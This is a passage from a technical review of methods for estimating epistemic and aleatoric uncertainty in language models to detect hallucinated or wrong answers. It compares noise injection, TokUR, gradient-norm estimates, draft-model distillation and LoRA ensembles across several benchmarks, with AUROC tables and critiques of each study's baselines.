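| 0.2 | 0.661 | 0.685 | 0.699 | 0.704 | 0.725 | 0.740 |
| 0.5 | 0.716 | 0.757 | 0.727 | 0.741 | 0.761 | 0.752 |
| 0.8 | 0.724 | 0.776 | 0.772 | 0.777 | 0.788 | 0.790 |
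| 1.0 | 0.723 | 0.771 | 0.777 | 0.783 | 0.781 | 0.782 |

Without noise, the AUROC levels off at temperatures between 0.8 and 1.0. The best temperature adds less than 0.01 to the main experiment's baseline, so fixing the temperature at 0.5 there explains only a small part of the gain from noise. With noise, the best AUROC is 0.790, 0.066 above the best for temperature alone. Noise still adds about 0.06 at temperatures of 0.8 and 1.0. Its benefit should shrink as the temperature rises towards its best value if noise only made up for a temperature that was too low.

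This is the strongest evidence in the study that noise adds something temperature can't, but it comes from one model and one question set, with temperatures no higher than 1.0. Song and colleagues found that semantic entropy was still improving at 1.4 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The no-noise column gives no sign that the same would happen here, but an average over many questions can level off while the results for individual questions keep changing.

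### A gain that arrives too early

The relationship between the amount of noise and the AUROC in the grid is also hard to explain. At a temperature of 1.0, the smallest noise raises the AUROC by 0.048, and the largest, which has 81 times the variance, raises it by 0.059. The smallest noise therefore provides about four fifths of the benefit. The pattern is similar at 0.8. At 0.5, noise with α = 0.01 does better than noise with α = 0.03 or 0.05.

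A model can be surprisingly sensitive to tiny disturbances, especially over a long chain of reasoning, where one changed token can lead to a different solution. But sampling at a temperature of 1.0 already changes many tokens. In the earlier two-answer illustration, noise and temperature combine into an effective temperature, and a little noise should matter most when the temperature is low. In the grid, however, the smallest noise adds the least at the lowest temperature, only 0.024.

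One possible explanation is that the no-noise results are too low, through chance or an unnoticed difference between the runs. If α = 0.01 is the baseline instead, larger noise adds 0.055 at a temperature of 0.2, but only 0.004 at 0.5, 0.015 at 0.8 and 0.012 at 1.0. These estimates are probably too cautious, since α = 0.01 worked best for Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA. A new set of no-noise responses and a run with α = 0.001 would help to show whether the model is very sensitive to noise or the no-noise baseline is poor.

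The results in the 0.5 row are also a reason for caution, because they fall from 0.757 to 0.727 and then rise to 0.761 as the noise increases. There is no obvious reason why tripling the noise would remove most of the benefit and a further increase would restore it, so the individual results are probably less certain than the reported intervals suggest.

### What noise does by itself

The experiments compare temperature plus noise with temperature alone, so they show what noise adds to temperature sampling. They do not show whether noise alone works better than temperature alone, because Liu and colleagues report no AUROC for noise at temperature zero in the paper or in their slides for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

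The closest evidence is a case study that compared noise alone with temperature alone, using Llama-2-7B-chat on GSM8K. With noise alone (α = 0.07), answer entropy tended to be higher on questions the model got wrong, so it provides some information about error even without temperature sampling.

Part of that difference arises because they counted a question as hallucinated if most of its ten answers were incorrect. When the answers are widely scattered, none makes up half of them, so the question counts as hallucinated even if the correct answer is the most frequent. If at least five of the ten answers are correct, the entropy can't exceed 1.50 nats, out of a possible 2.30. Every question with an entropy above 1.50 therefore counts as hallucinated by definition. Classifying each question by whether its most frequent answer is correct avoids this problem.

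Liu and colleagues conclude from the case study that combining the two kinds of uncertainty works best. The combination beats temperature alone, but without an AUROC for noise alone, they can't show that it also beats noise. The correlation of 0.58 between the two entropies doesn't show this either, because one ranking can differ from another without being more accurate.

On this model and these questions, noise alone might well match or beat temperature alone. In the first row of the grid, the temperature is 0.2, so sampling rarely chooses an unlikely token, and with strong noise much of the disagreement should come from the noise. The AUROC in this row reaches 0.740, compared with 0.724 for the best temperature without noise. Sampling randomness still contributes something, since a temperature of 0.2 without noise has an AUROC of 0.661.

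### Where the noise goes and how disagreement is scored

The benefit does not seem to depend on which layers receive the noise. On CSQA, Liu and colleagues added noise to the lower, middle or upper layers and chose its size separately for each. The AUROC was 0.700 for the lower layers, 0.697 for the middle and 0.691 for the upper, compared with 0.676 without noise. These differences between layers are too small to rank them, so the test gives no reason to prefer the upper layers, which the main experiments use.

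The model in this test is probably mislabelled. Liu and colleagues describe it as Llama-2-7B-chat, but its baseline on CSQA differs from the 0.706 listed for that model in the main table. The baseline and the upper-layer result both match the row for Llama-2-13B-chat to four digits. The layer numbers they give are for a model with 32 layers, while the 13B model has 40, so it is unclear which layers they perturbed. The general finding that several locations work may still hold, but the test isn't additional evidence about the 7B model.

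Using more responses improved results for Llama-2-7B-chat on GSM8K with and without noise, and the noisy version stayed ahead as the number rose to 20. Its advantage is therefore not specific to using ten responses.

Liu and colleagues also replaced answer entropy with three other scores for Llama-2-7B-chat on TriviaQA. Adding noise with α = 0.09 raised the AUROC from 0.793 to 0.799 for predictive entropy, from 0.774 to 0.789 for lexical similarity, and from 0.757 to 0.772 for semantic entropy. The choice of score made a bigger difference than the noise. Predictive entropy without noise did better than any of the other scores with noise, including answer entropy at 0.751.

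### Noise in the attention weights

No independent group appears to have repeated these experiments, and none of the models is newer than 2024. The closest related work, *TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), adds noise to the weights themselves and uses it to score solutions to reasoning problems.

They perturb the weight matrices that produce queries and keys, the vectors an attention block compares to decide which earlier tokens are relevant. For each matrix *W*<sub>0</sub>, they compute a singular value decomposition, which breaks it into separate directions ordered by strength. The perturbed matrix is

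$$W = W_0 + U'\epsilon^\top, \qquad \epsilon_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_q^2)$$

where *U*′ contains the few strongest output directions. The noise is low-rank, like a LoRA adapter, but no training is needed.

The unmodified model writes the solution, and several perturbed copies then predict each of its tokens. The entropy of their averaged prediction is the total uncertainty, which the entropy decomposition splits into an aleatoric part and an epistemic part, the mutual information. A solution's score for each type of uncertainty is the sum over its tokens. This avoids the grading problem in the noise injection study, because every score applies to the same answer. It also makes mutual information practical to compute for long texts, because the calculation runs one token at a time on a text that has already been written.

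Liu and colleagues keep the same parameter noise for a whole response, but Zhang and colleagues assume new parameters at every token. The total uncertainty that Zhang and colleagues measure therefore describes a model whose parameters change during the response. It can't represent one plausible model producing a different line of reasoning from start to finish.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, competition problems from MATH500, and 5,000 difficult problems from DeepScaleR. The table gives selected AUROCs for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Self-Certainty and DeepConf are confidence scores based on the unmodified model's token probabilities.

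| Score | GSM8K, 1B | MATH500, 1B | DeepScaleR, 1B | GSM8K, 8B | MATH500, 8B | DeepScaleR, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.506 | 0.473 | 0.463 | 0.556 | 0.629 | 0.677 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.712 | 0.571 | 0.561 | 0.740 | 0.580 | 0.559 |
| Self-Certainty | 0.734 | 0.712 | 0.719 | 0.806 | 0.764 | 0.767 |
| DeepConf | 0.757 | 0.718 | 0.717 | 0.833 | 0.719 | 0.731 |
| TokUR, total | 0.751 | 0.806 | 0.836 | 0.810 | 0.825 | 0.853 |
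| TokUR, aleatoric | 0.750 | 0.806 | 0.835 | 0.810 | 0.824 | 0.853 |
| TokUR, epistemic | 0.718 | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.783 | 0.829 | 0.849 |

All three TokUR scores do much better than the alternatives on the two harder sets. On GSM8K, DeepConf has a higher AUROC with both models, although Zhang and colleagues write that TokUR consistently outperforms the baselines.

The table can't show that perturbation beats repeated sampling. Semantic entropy does badly in it, but Zhang and colleagues say that this measure was designed for short answers and isn't directly comparable. They did not include the entropy of the final answers, which is the natural sampling score for mathematical problems and the one Liu and colleagues used.

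The noise may also contribute little to the result. The total and aleatoric AUROCs never differ by more than 0.0004, so adding the epistemic part to the aleatoric part hardly changes the ranking. The aleatoric part is the average token entropy of the perturbed models. If the noise is small, this should be close to the token entropy of the unmodified model, which can be computed without perturbing anything.

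Length could explain much of TokUR's advantage over predictive entropy. TokUR adds up uncertainty across tokens, so at the same average uncertainty per token, a solution twice as long gets twice the score, and failed attempts at hard problems often run long. Zhang and colleagues use the chain rule for entropy to prove that the sum is a legitimate estimate of uncertainty over whole texts, but it still favors short solutions. Predictive entropy is often divided by length. If Zhang and colleagues did this in their baseline, its AUROC of 0.571 on MATH500 differs from TokUR's 0.806 largely because the baseline averages over tokens while TokUR sums. The right control would be the summed token entropy of the unmodified model.

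Question difficulty is also part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues sorted 5,500 mathematical questions into eleven levels by how often Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct failed them in ten attempts. Among solutions written by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, wrong ones had higher uncertainty scores than right ones at every level, so the scores reflect more than question difficulty. But the AUROC tended to fall as the questions became harder.

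They then tried other tasks with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. On three sets of logic puzzles, the AUROC for total uncertainty was between 0.58 and 0.71, while the four baselines were near or below chance. On programming problems it was 0.632, about the same as DeepConf at 0.636. On FactScore, which checks the individual claims in a longer text, 52.4% of the claims were correct overall. This rose to 61.5% in the half of the texts with the lowest aleatoric uncertainty, but fell to 45.3% in the half with the lowest epistemic uncertainty, so choosing texts by low epistemic uncertainty was worse than choosing at random.

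Epistemic uncertainty did better at choosing among solutions to the same problem. Zhang and colleagues generated 64 solutions to each MATH500 problem and used each score to guide a vote. With the 1B model, voting by epistemic uncertainty got 35.4% of the problems right, compared with 33.6% for aleatoric uncertainty and 33.3% for DeepConf. With the 8B model, the figures were 60.9%, 59.4% and 59.7%. The gains are small, but they suggest that epistemic uncertainty contains some information that aleatoric uncertainty doesn't.

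*Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) reports another group's test of TokUR, which reduces the problem of length. The researchers used TokUR and ordinary entropy separately to flag the most uncertain 10% or 20% of the reasoning steps in unreliable responses. They scored each step by its highest or average token uncertainty, so neither method benefited from adding up tokens.

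Using the highest token score, TokUR beat entropy in 11 of 12 comparisons across three models and two kinds of problem. For Mistral on mathematics, with 20% of steps flagged, TokUR scored 0.44 and entropy scored 0.24. Using average token scores, TokUR won ten comparisons, tied one and lost one. This suggests that weight noise can reveal something that token entropy misses. But CCP, another baseline, did better than TokUR's highest token score in all four comparisons on Qwen.

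## Does epistemic uncertainty alone separate right answers from wrong ones?

The entropy of noisy samples mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so a gain from adding noise doesn't show that the epistemic part can detect errors on its own. If wrong answers come mainly from gaps in what a model learned, the epistemic part should rank answers well by itself, and probably better than the aleatoric part. Grünefeld and colleagues tested this with the gradient norm estimate, which gives a separate score for each part.

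The experiments used compressed versions of four models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.2-3B, OLMo 1B and Phi-4. The questions came from TriviaQA, which covers facts such as the name of Michael Jackson's 1988 autobiography, and TruthfulQA, which contains questions that many people answer wrongly, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. Another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as a reference answer.

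For each score, they trained a logistic regression to predict whether an answer was correct. They then averaged the AUROC over 300 bootstrap runs, which repeat the test on resampled data. The table gives the averages over the four models.

| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Entropy over ungrouped texts | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Aleatoric estimate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
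| Epistemic estimate | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Aleatoric and epistemic together | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The epistemic estimate alone was close to chance at separating right answers from wrong ones on TriviaQA, and only slightly better on TruthfulQA. The aleatoric estimate did better on both, although it needs only token probabilities and no gradient.

Adding the epistemic estimate to the aleatoric one raised the AUROC by 0.027 on TruthfulQA (95% interval 0.002 to 0.054) and by 0.006 on TriviaQA, where the interval included zero. The combined score had an advantage in this comparison because its regression could use two inputs instead of one.

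The combined estimate had an AUROC of 0.61 on TriviaQA, almost the same as on TruthfulQA. Grünefeld and colleagues nevertheless emphasise the contrast between the two question sets, and their abstract says the estimate falls to near chance on TriviaQA. P(True) changed most, falling from 0.69 on TruthfulQA to 0.55 on TriviaQA.

### Asking the model to judge its own answer

P(True) is measured by asking the model whether its own answer is correct. In this experiment, the prompt contained the question, the answer and five alternatives sampled from the same model. P(True) can therefore reflect agreement among the samples as well as the model's judgement of the answer, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

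Neither source of information helps much with popular misconceptions. A model that has learned one will probably repeat it in the alternatives and then judge it true, which may be why P(True) did so much worse on TruthfulQA.

The rank correlation between P(True) and the epistemic estimate was about −0.2, ranging from −0.10 to −0.27 across the models and question sets. Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that the two scores capture largely complementary information. The correlation would also be weak if one score were mostly noise, and the epistemic estimate may be that noisy, since its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.52. A regression on both scores would show whether the epistemic estimate adds anything to P(True), but they report no such test.

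### Why the gradient might miss factual errors

Grünefeld and colleagues' explanation is that a model can make factual errors even when plausible parameter settings agree. A model may have memorised the right title of a book or a distorted version of it, and can be equally confident either way. On TruthfulQA, they argue, a popular falsehood competes with the truth, so plausible parameter settings are more likely to disagree.

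If they are right, the problem affects every method that perturbs parameters. But they tested only the gradient norm, which may have failed because it reflects only small parameter changes or because it assumes equal variances.

The epistemic estimate's weakness on confident answers can't fully explain the result, because the aleatoric estimate has the same weakness. For a one-token answer, the epistemic estimate is the square of the aleatoric one multiplied by a term for how sensitive the log odds are to the parameters. If that sensitivity were the same for every question, the two estimates would rank answers identically and have the same AUROC. On TriviaQA, the aleatoric estimate reached 0.60 and the epistemic estimate only 0.52, so the sensitivity term seems to have made the ranking worse.

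The assumption of equal variances could be responsible, since the correct variances could give a quite different ranking by sensitivity. Averaging gradients over tokens could also be responsible, since it tends to give longer answers lower scores. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations from the one Grünefeld and colleagues propose.

### A score that can point either way

The models differ widely, which the averages don't show. The table gives the AUROC of the epistemic estimate alone. "Own" means the regression was trained on the same model's answers, and "transferred" means it was trained on the other three models' answers.

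| Model | TriviaQA, own | TriviaQA, transferred | TruthfulQA, own | TruthfulQA, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Phi-4 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

The regression trained on other models failed to transfer, with an average AUROC of 0.44 on TriviaQA and 0.48 on TruthfulQA. A logistic regression with one input can only keep the order of the scores or reverse it, so the transferred AUROC should be close to either the model's own AUROC or one minus it. In five of the eight cases it is exactly one minus the model's own AUROC, so the regression had learned the wrong direction from the other models. Grünefeld and colleagues recommend calibrating the estimate for each model instead of using a universal threshold, but the choice of threshold doesn't affect AUROC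 and so can't explain this failure.

The poor result may be partly due to the design of the test. Grünefeld and colleagues also tried dividing each model's scores by the squared length of its parameter vector. This can't change the order of the answers within a model, yet it raised OLMo's transferred AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.45 to 0.55. The direction the regression learned must therefore have depended partly on differences in gradient size between models. If one model has large gradients and also makes many mistakes, a regression on the pooled data can wrongly treat large gradients as a sign of mistakes within every model.

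Using regression also makes the results for a single model hard to interpret. AUROC is normally calculated by treating a higher score as a sign of a wrong answer, but here the regression determines the direction. Grünefeld and colleagues take Phi-4's low transferred results to mean that its larger gradients occurred with correct answers. If so, its AUROC of 0.63 on TruthfulQA, the best for the epistemic estimate on either dataset, came from treating *low* epistemic uncertainty as a sign of error. Someone without labelled answers would probably assume the opposite and get an AUROC of 0.37.

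On TriviaQA, Phi-4's AUROC was below chance even when the regression was fitted to Phi-4's own answers. A few very large gradients could cause this because the regression's direction depends on the average scores of right and wrong answers, which extreme values can shift, while AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

On TruthfulQA, combining the estimates also helped only Phi-4 and OLMo. It raised the AUROC by 0.10 for Phi-4 and 0.06 for OLMo over the aleatoric estimate alone, but lowered it slightly for both Llama models. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that the Llama models had seen more relevant training data, which left less epistemic uncertainty to exploit. That is possible, but four models are too few to test it. Their correlation analysis lists only 455 TruthfulQA questions for Phi-4. Even if all of them are in the test set, an AUROC of 0.63 has a standard error of about 0.03.

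### An unusually weak baseline

Semantic entropy did much worse in this experiment than in other studies of the same or similar models on TriviaQA. Its AUROC was 0.56 for Llama-2-7B-chat, compared with 0.757 in Liu and colleagues' test without noise. It was 0.51 for Llama-3.2-3B, while *Small Updates, Big Doubts* reported at least 0.816 for the instruction-tuned version.

Grünefeld and colleagues drew ten samples per question but don't report the sampling temperature or prompts. A very low temperature is one possible cause, since it greatly reduced the AUROC of semantic entropy in Song and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The compressed weights or errors in grouping the answers may also have contributed. Poor grading is less likely, because P(True) reached 0.75 for Llama-2-7B-chat with the same grades.

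The experiment is therefore not good evidence that the gradient scores beat temperature sampling. If semantic entropy had done as well on TriviaQA as in the other studies, it would have beaten every gradient score by a wide margin. Better sampling might also shrink the combined estimate's lead on TruthfulQA, which was 0.63 to 0.54.

The epistemic estimate's poor result is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how the samples were drawn. On TriviaQA, the estimate was close to chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and it did worse than an aleatoric estimate from the same calculation.

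### Uncertainty while the model reasons

The gradient norm did better when Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues applied it to the reasoning before the answer. Besides uncertainty about the final answer, they measured uncertainty about each next token as the model wrote its solution by greedy decoding. They summarised each series of measurements with five numbers: the averages over the first quarter, middle half and last quarter of the solution, the slope of a fitted straight line, and how well that line fitted.

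A separate logistic regression for each model and question set then used these five numbers to predict whether the final answer was right. The table gives AUROCs on held-out solutions for uncertainty about the next token.

| Model | GSM8K, entropy | GSM8K, *p*(1 − *p*) | GSM8K, gradient norm | ProntoQA, entropy | ProntoQA, *p*(1 − *p*) | ProntoQA, gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.717 | 0.705 | 0.778 | 0.811 | 0.776 | 0.712 |
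| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.684 | 0.679 | 0.757 | 0.532 | 0.520 | 0.512 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.788 | 0.786 | 0.738 | 0.544 | 0.562 | 0.517 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B | 0.703 | 0.615 | 0.736 | 0.664 | 0.679 | 0.504 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.723 | 0.717 | 0.549 | 0.600 | 0.558 | 0.528 |

They describe the epistemic results as slightly lower than the others, but the individual results are more mixed. On GSM8K, the gradient norm beat entropy for three of the five models but did much worse for Qwen3. It averaged 0.712, almost the same as entropy at 0.723. On ProntoQA, the gradient norm did worse than entropy for every model, averaging 0.555 compared with 0.630. For uncertainty about the final answer on GSM8K, the gradient norm averaged 0.608 and entropy averaged 0.661.

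Most of these AUROCs have standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.09 across the five test portions, so the smaller differences mean little. But for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, five numbers from the gradient norm did almost as well as a regression using the 30 numbers from all the measures, which reached an AUROC of 0.783. So epistemic estimates can apparently contain useful information about errors in mathematical reasoning.

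Wrong solutions tended to have higher epistemic uncertainty about the next token but lower epistemic uncertainty about the final answer, so more epistemic uncertainty doesn't always mean more errors. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues take the higher next-token uncertainty to mean that the steps of a wrong solution have less support in the training data.

The change in epistemic uncertainty about the next token over the course of a solution also differed between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, this uncertainty fell less steeply on wrong solutions than on right ones. In DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, which were trained specifically to reason, it fell more steeply on wrong ones. Unlike a fixed rule, a regression fitted to each model can handle such differences.

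Solution length might explain some of the results. If uncertainty falls by the same total amount over a solution twice as long, the fitted slope is half as steep. Wrong solutions are often longer, so the slope could help predict errors simply because it reflects length. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues do not report how well length alone predicts errors.

Formatting also affects the measurements. In one right and one wrong solution by Qwen3 to two versions of a probability question, the largest relative peaks in uncertainty came at the start of the text and at the heading before the final answer. The paper attributes these peaks to the way the text divides into tokens. A smaller peak in the wrong solution, about 2.4 times the average over the surrounding 200 tokens, coincided with a real mistake: the model interpreted "how much more likely" as a ratio instead of a difference. One pair of solutions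 isn't enough to establish how often such peaks coincide with errors.

The study doesn't compare epistemic uncertainty with temperature sampling, because each model wrote only one solution per question. Its main outside baseline was Self-Certainty, which had an AUROC of 0.491 for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.806 for Self-Certainty with the instruction-tuned version of that model. The large lead over Self-Certainty may therefore be due to another unusually weak baseline.

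### Earlier work that expected a link

Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier conclude from their results on TriviaQA that epistemic uncertainty may be less useful for detecting hallucinations than earlier work assumed. The works they cite for that assumption include *Negative Nudging to Quantify the LLM Hallucination* (Han, Raglin and Summers-Stay, 2025) and the noise injection study, which tested noise together with sampling.

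They also cite Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, who call high epistemic uncertainty a direct indicator of potential confabulation. Park and colleagues estimate it with draft models, small models that can speed up a large one by proposing tokens for it to check. Let *q*<sub>1</sub>, …, *q<sub>K</sub>* be the drafts' predictions, *q̄* their average, and *p<sub>T</sub>* the large model's prediction averaged over plausible parameter settings. Their estimate is

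$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\|\,p_T) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\|\,\bar q) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,p_T)$$

The first term on the right measures how much the drafts disagree, and the second measures how far their average is from the large model's prediction. The sum equals the large model's epistemic uncertainty only if the drafts vary in the same way as the large model's plausible parameter settings. A small model may also differ from a large one because it is less capable, so the score could partly measure how hard a passage is for a weaker model.

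The large model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the drafts, Park and colleagues trained six copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on different portions of the large model's answers to GSM8K questions. They also added random noise to the parameters of three copies of the large model and used the disagreement among those copies as a reference value for epistemic uncertainty. That value depends on how much noise they added, so it isn't an independent measure of what the model failed to learn.

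Training the drafts brought the estimate much closer to the reference, reducing the root-mean-square error from 0.327 to 0.204. But the AUROC for detecting wrong answers barely changed, from 0.785 with the untrained drafts to 0.784 with the trained ones. TokUR, which adds noise to the large model itself, had an AUROC of 0.782. The rank correlation with the reference was already 0.88 before training, so the ranking had limited room to change, but the result still gives no sign that measuring epistemic uncertainty more accurately helps detect wrong answers.

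An AUROC of 0.78 is much better than chance, so epistemic scores can detect errors on GSM8K. Park and colleagues did not test whether ordinary entropy or repeated sampling would do as well. Other scores might do better. In Zhang and colleagues' test with the same model and question set, both TokUR's aleatoric score and DeepConf beat TokUR's epistemic score.

Whether using draft models reduces computation depends on their size. By Park and colleagues' count, six drafts with 3 billion parameters each plus one pass through the large model take 1.08 times as much computation as TokUR's three passes. With 1-billion-parameter drafts, the ratio falls to 0.58, and the AUROC is 0.778.

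Epistemic uncertainty may be most useful as a supplement to other scores. In *Beyond Output Confidence*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) measure how stable an answer remains over several stochastic forward passes (runs through the model with some randomness) and combine this with output uncertainty. On three question-answering benchmarks, the combination detected hallucinations better than strong baselines that used output uncertainty alone. The gains were larger on hallucinations constructed to be hard to detect. A model can be confidently wrong in these cases, so measuring stability adds more than it does when the output already looks uncertain.

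## What do trained ensembles and Bayesian adapters show?

The ideal way to measure epistemic uncertainty is to compare several models that all fit the data. Separately trained adapters and Bayesian posteriors over adapters come closer to this ideal than noise injection or the gradient norm. If epistemic uncertainty is a good sign of error, the link should be clearest with these methods.

Manchingal and colleagues compared trained ensembles and Bayesian adapters with repeated sampling on three instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained five LoRA adapters for each model. At the first token of the answer, they measured the total entropy of the adapters' averaged prediction and the mutual information, which is the part of that entropy that comes from disagreement among the adapters. They also drew 20 parameter settings from a Laplace posterior around one adapter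 and calculated the total entropy of the resulting predictions. For semantic entropy, they sampled 16 answers at a temperature of 0.8 from the model without any adapter.

The open-ended questions came from TriviaQA, with and without a supporting passage, and from CoQA, a set of conversations about passages. OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge contain multiple-choice science questions. The table gives the AUROCs for detecting errors with Gemma-2-9B. One Laplace posterior treats the adapter's weights as independent, and the other keeps some of the correlations between them. The last row is for a score that Manchingal and colleagues propose.

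| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA, passage | TriviaQA, closed-book | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model, first-token entropy | 0.786 | 0.850 | 0.729 | 0.866 | 0.762 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.709 | 0.811 | 0.723 | 0.535 | 0.530 |
| Laplace, independent weights | 0.822 | 0.850 | 0.789 | 0.924 | 0.805 |
| Laplace, correlated weights | 0.812 | 0.845 | 0.792 | 0.931 | 0.819 |
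| Ensemble, total entropy | 0.806 | 0.847 | 0.777 | 0.944 | 0.834 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 0.723 | 0.787 | 0.706 | 0.941 | 0.815 |
| Lowest adapter probability | 0.844 | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.942 | 0.830 |

On closed-book TriviaQA, where the model has to answer from memory, the Laplace posteriors and the ensemble's total entropy had higher AUROCs than semantic entropy (0.78 to 0.79, compared with 0.72). The ensemble's mutual information, its purest measure of epistemic uncertainty, did slightly worse than semantic entropy. Each open-ended test had only 250 questions, and about a quarter of the answers were wrong, so each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04. The higher AUROCs on TriviaQA could therefore be partly due to chance.

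Semantic entropy was also a weak baseline. The first-token entropy of the unmodified model, which takes one pass and no sampling, did at least as well on every question set. On TriviaQA with a passage, first-token entropy matched the best score in the table. Semantic entropy was near chance on the multiple-choice questions, probably because it relied on an entailment model to compare the meanings of single letters. A variant that compared the letters directly reached 0.67 and 0.63. Semantic entropy was zero for most questions, so it could not rank them. A higher temperature might have separated some of them.

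The Laplace results depend on an assumption about the size of the noise. Manchingal and colleagues estimated the curvature of the loss from only 200 training examples, and most directions in the adapter's parameter space showed no curvature, so the posterior in those directions is the same as the prior. They set the prior's variance to the average squared weight of the adapter, which makes the noise typically as large as the weights. An earlier version used a fixed prior that made the noise 25 to 45 times the size of the weights, and the model's predictions became almost uniform.

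### Total entropy and disagreement on three models

For Llama and Qwen, the main comparison with other methods uses accuracy at 80% coverage, which is the accuracy after discarding the most uncertain fifth of answers. This metric depends both on how many answers were right to begin with and on how well the uncertainty score ranks them, so it is hard to use for comparing methods that score different answers.

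Even so, the results give little evidence that the Laplace posteriors generally improve on sampling. On closed-book TriviaQA, accuracy at 80% coverage with Llama was 81.0% for semantic entropy and at most 78.5% for the Laplace posteriors. With Qwen, it was 62.0% for semantic entropy and 55.5% for both posteriors. On CoQA, the two approaches were within half a percentage point of each other for both models.

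The comparison within the ensemble is cleaner because total entropy and mutual information rank the same answers. The table gives the accuracy for all answers and after removing the most uncertain fifth according to each score.

| Model | Question set | All answers | Total entropy | Mutual information | Lowest adapter probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | CoQA | 78% | 84.5% | 82.5% | 85.0% |
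| Gemma-2-9B | TriviaQA, passage | 83% | 92.0% | 88.0% | 91.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | TriviaQA, closed-book | 76% | 83.5% | 78.0% | 84.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CoQA | 75% | 84.0% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA, passage | 86% | 94.0% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA, closed-book | 77% | 85.0% | 79.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CoQA | 74% | 74.3% | 79.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA, passage | 76% | 90.5% | 84.0% | 86.0% |
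| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA, closed-book | 56% | 66.0% | 59.5% | 62.0% |

Total entropy did better than mutual information in eight of the nine cases. The difference is especially clear on closed-book TriviaQA, where discarding the answers with the highest total entropy raised accuracy by 7.5 to 10 percentage points, compared with 2 to 3.5 points for mutual information.

The exception is Qwen on CoQA, where total entropy barely improved accuracy over keeping every answer, while mutual information raised it by 5 points. Mutual information also did better than total entropy on ARC-Challenge with Llama (85.3% compared with 81.0%). The adapters for that test were trained on OpenBookQA, so the questions were less like their training data. But mutual information did no better on the same test with Gemma or Qwen.

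### Disagreement about unfamiliar passages

Manchingal and colleagues also tested whether each score could detect corrupted input. On CoQA and TriviaQA, they replaced the passage but kept the question, then measured how often the score was higher for a corrupted prompt than for an intact one. Mutual information usually did better than total entropy on this test.

| Model | CoQA, total entropy | CoQA, mutual information | TriviaQA, total entropy | TriviaQA, mutual information |
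|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.830 | 0.854 | 0.683 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.837 | 0.863 | 0.817 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.797 | 0.786 | 0.749 | 0.836 |

For Gemma on CoQA, mutual information was worse than total entropy at finding errors (0.72 compared with 0.81) but better at finding corrupted passages (0.85 compared with 0.83). The second difference is small for a test with 250 prompts of each kind, but mutual information was better at finding corrupted passages in five of the six comparisons. The exception was again Qwen on CoQA, where mutual information was better at finding errors and worse at finding corrupted passages. On ARC-Challenge, where the corruption replaced the question and kept the answer options, Gemma's mutual information was worse than its total entropy at detecting the corruption (0.702 compared with 0.742).

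One interpretation is that disagreement among adapters tracks unfamiliar input more closely than it tracks error. The adapters learned to answer from relevant passages, and nothing in their training determined how they should respond to irrelevant ones, so their responses differ. On an ordinary hard question, however, all five adapters may split their probability between the same two answers, which produces high total entropy with little disagreement.

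CoQA alone can't establish this, because replacing the passage also made most of the answers wrong. Accuracy fell from 74–78% to 12–14%, so a score that detects corrupted CoQA passages also detects errors of a particular kind. TriviaQA is more informative, because the models still got 56% to 67% of the questions right when the passage was corrupted. Mutual information was better than total entropy at detecting the corruption with all three models, although most of the answers it flagged as unusual would have been right.

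Mutual information may also do badly at finding errors because both ensemble scores are calculated from only the first token, and the adapters sometimes favour different first tokens for the same answer. Manchingal and colleagues give an example from CoQA in which Llama is given a passage about Diwali and asked what people make for the event. Three adapters favour the token "special" and two favour "Special", but all five give at least 78% of their probability to answers with the same, correct meaning. Counting only those two tokens, the total entropy is 0.67 nats and the mutual information is 0.36, so more than half of the apparent uncertainty comes from differences between the adapters over capitalization.

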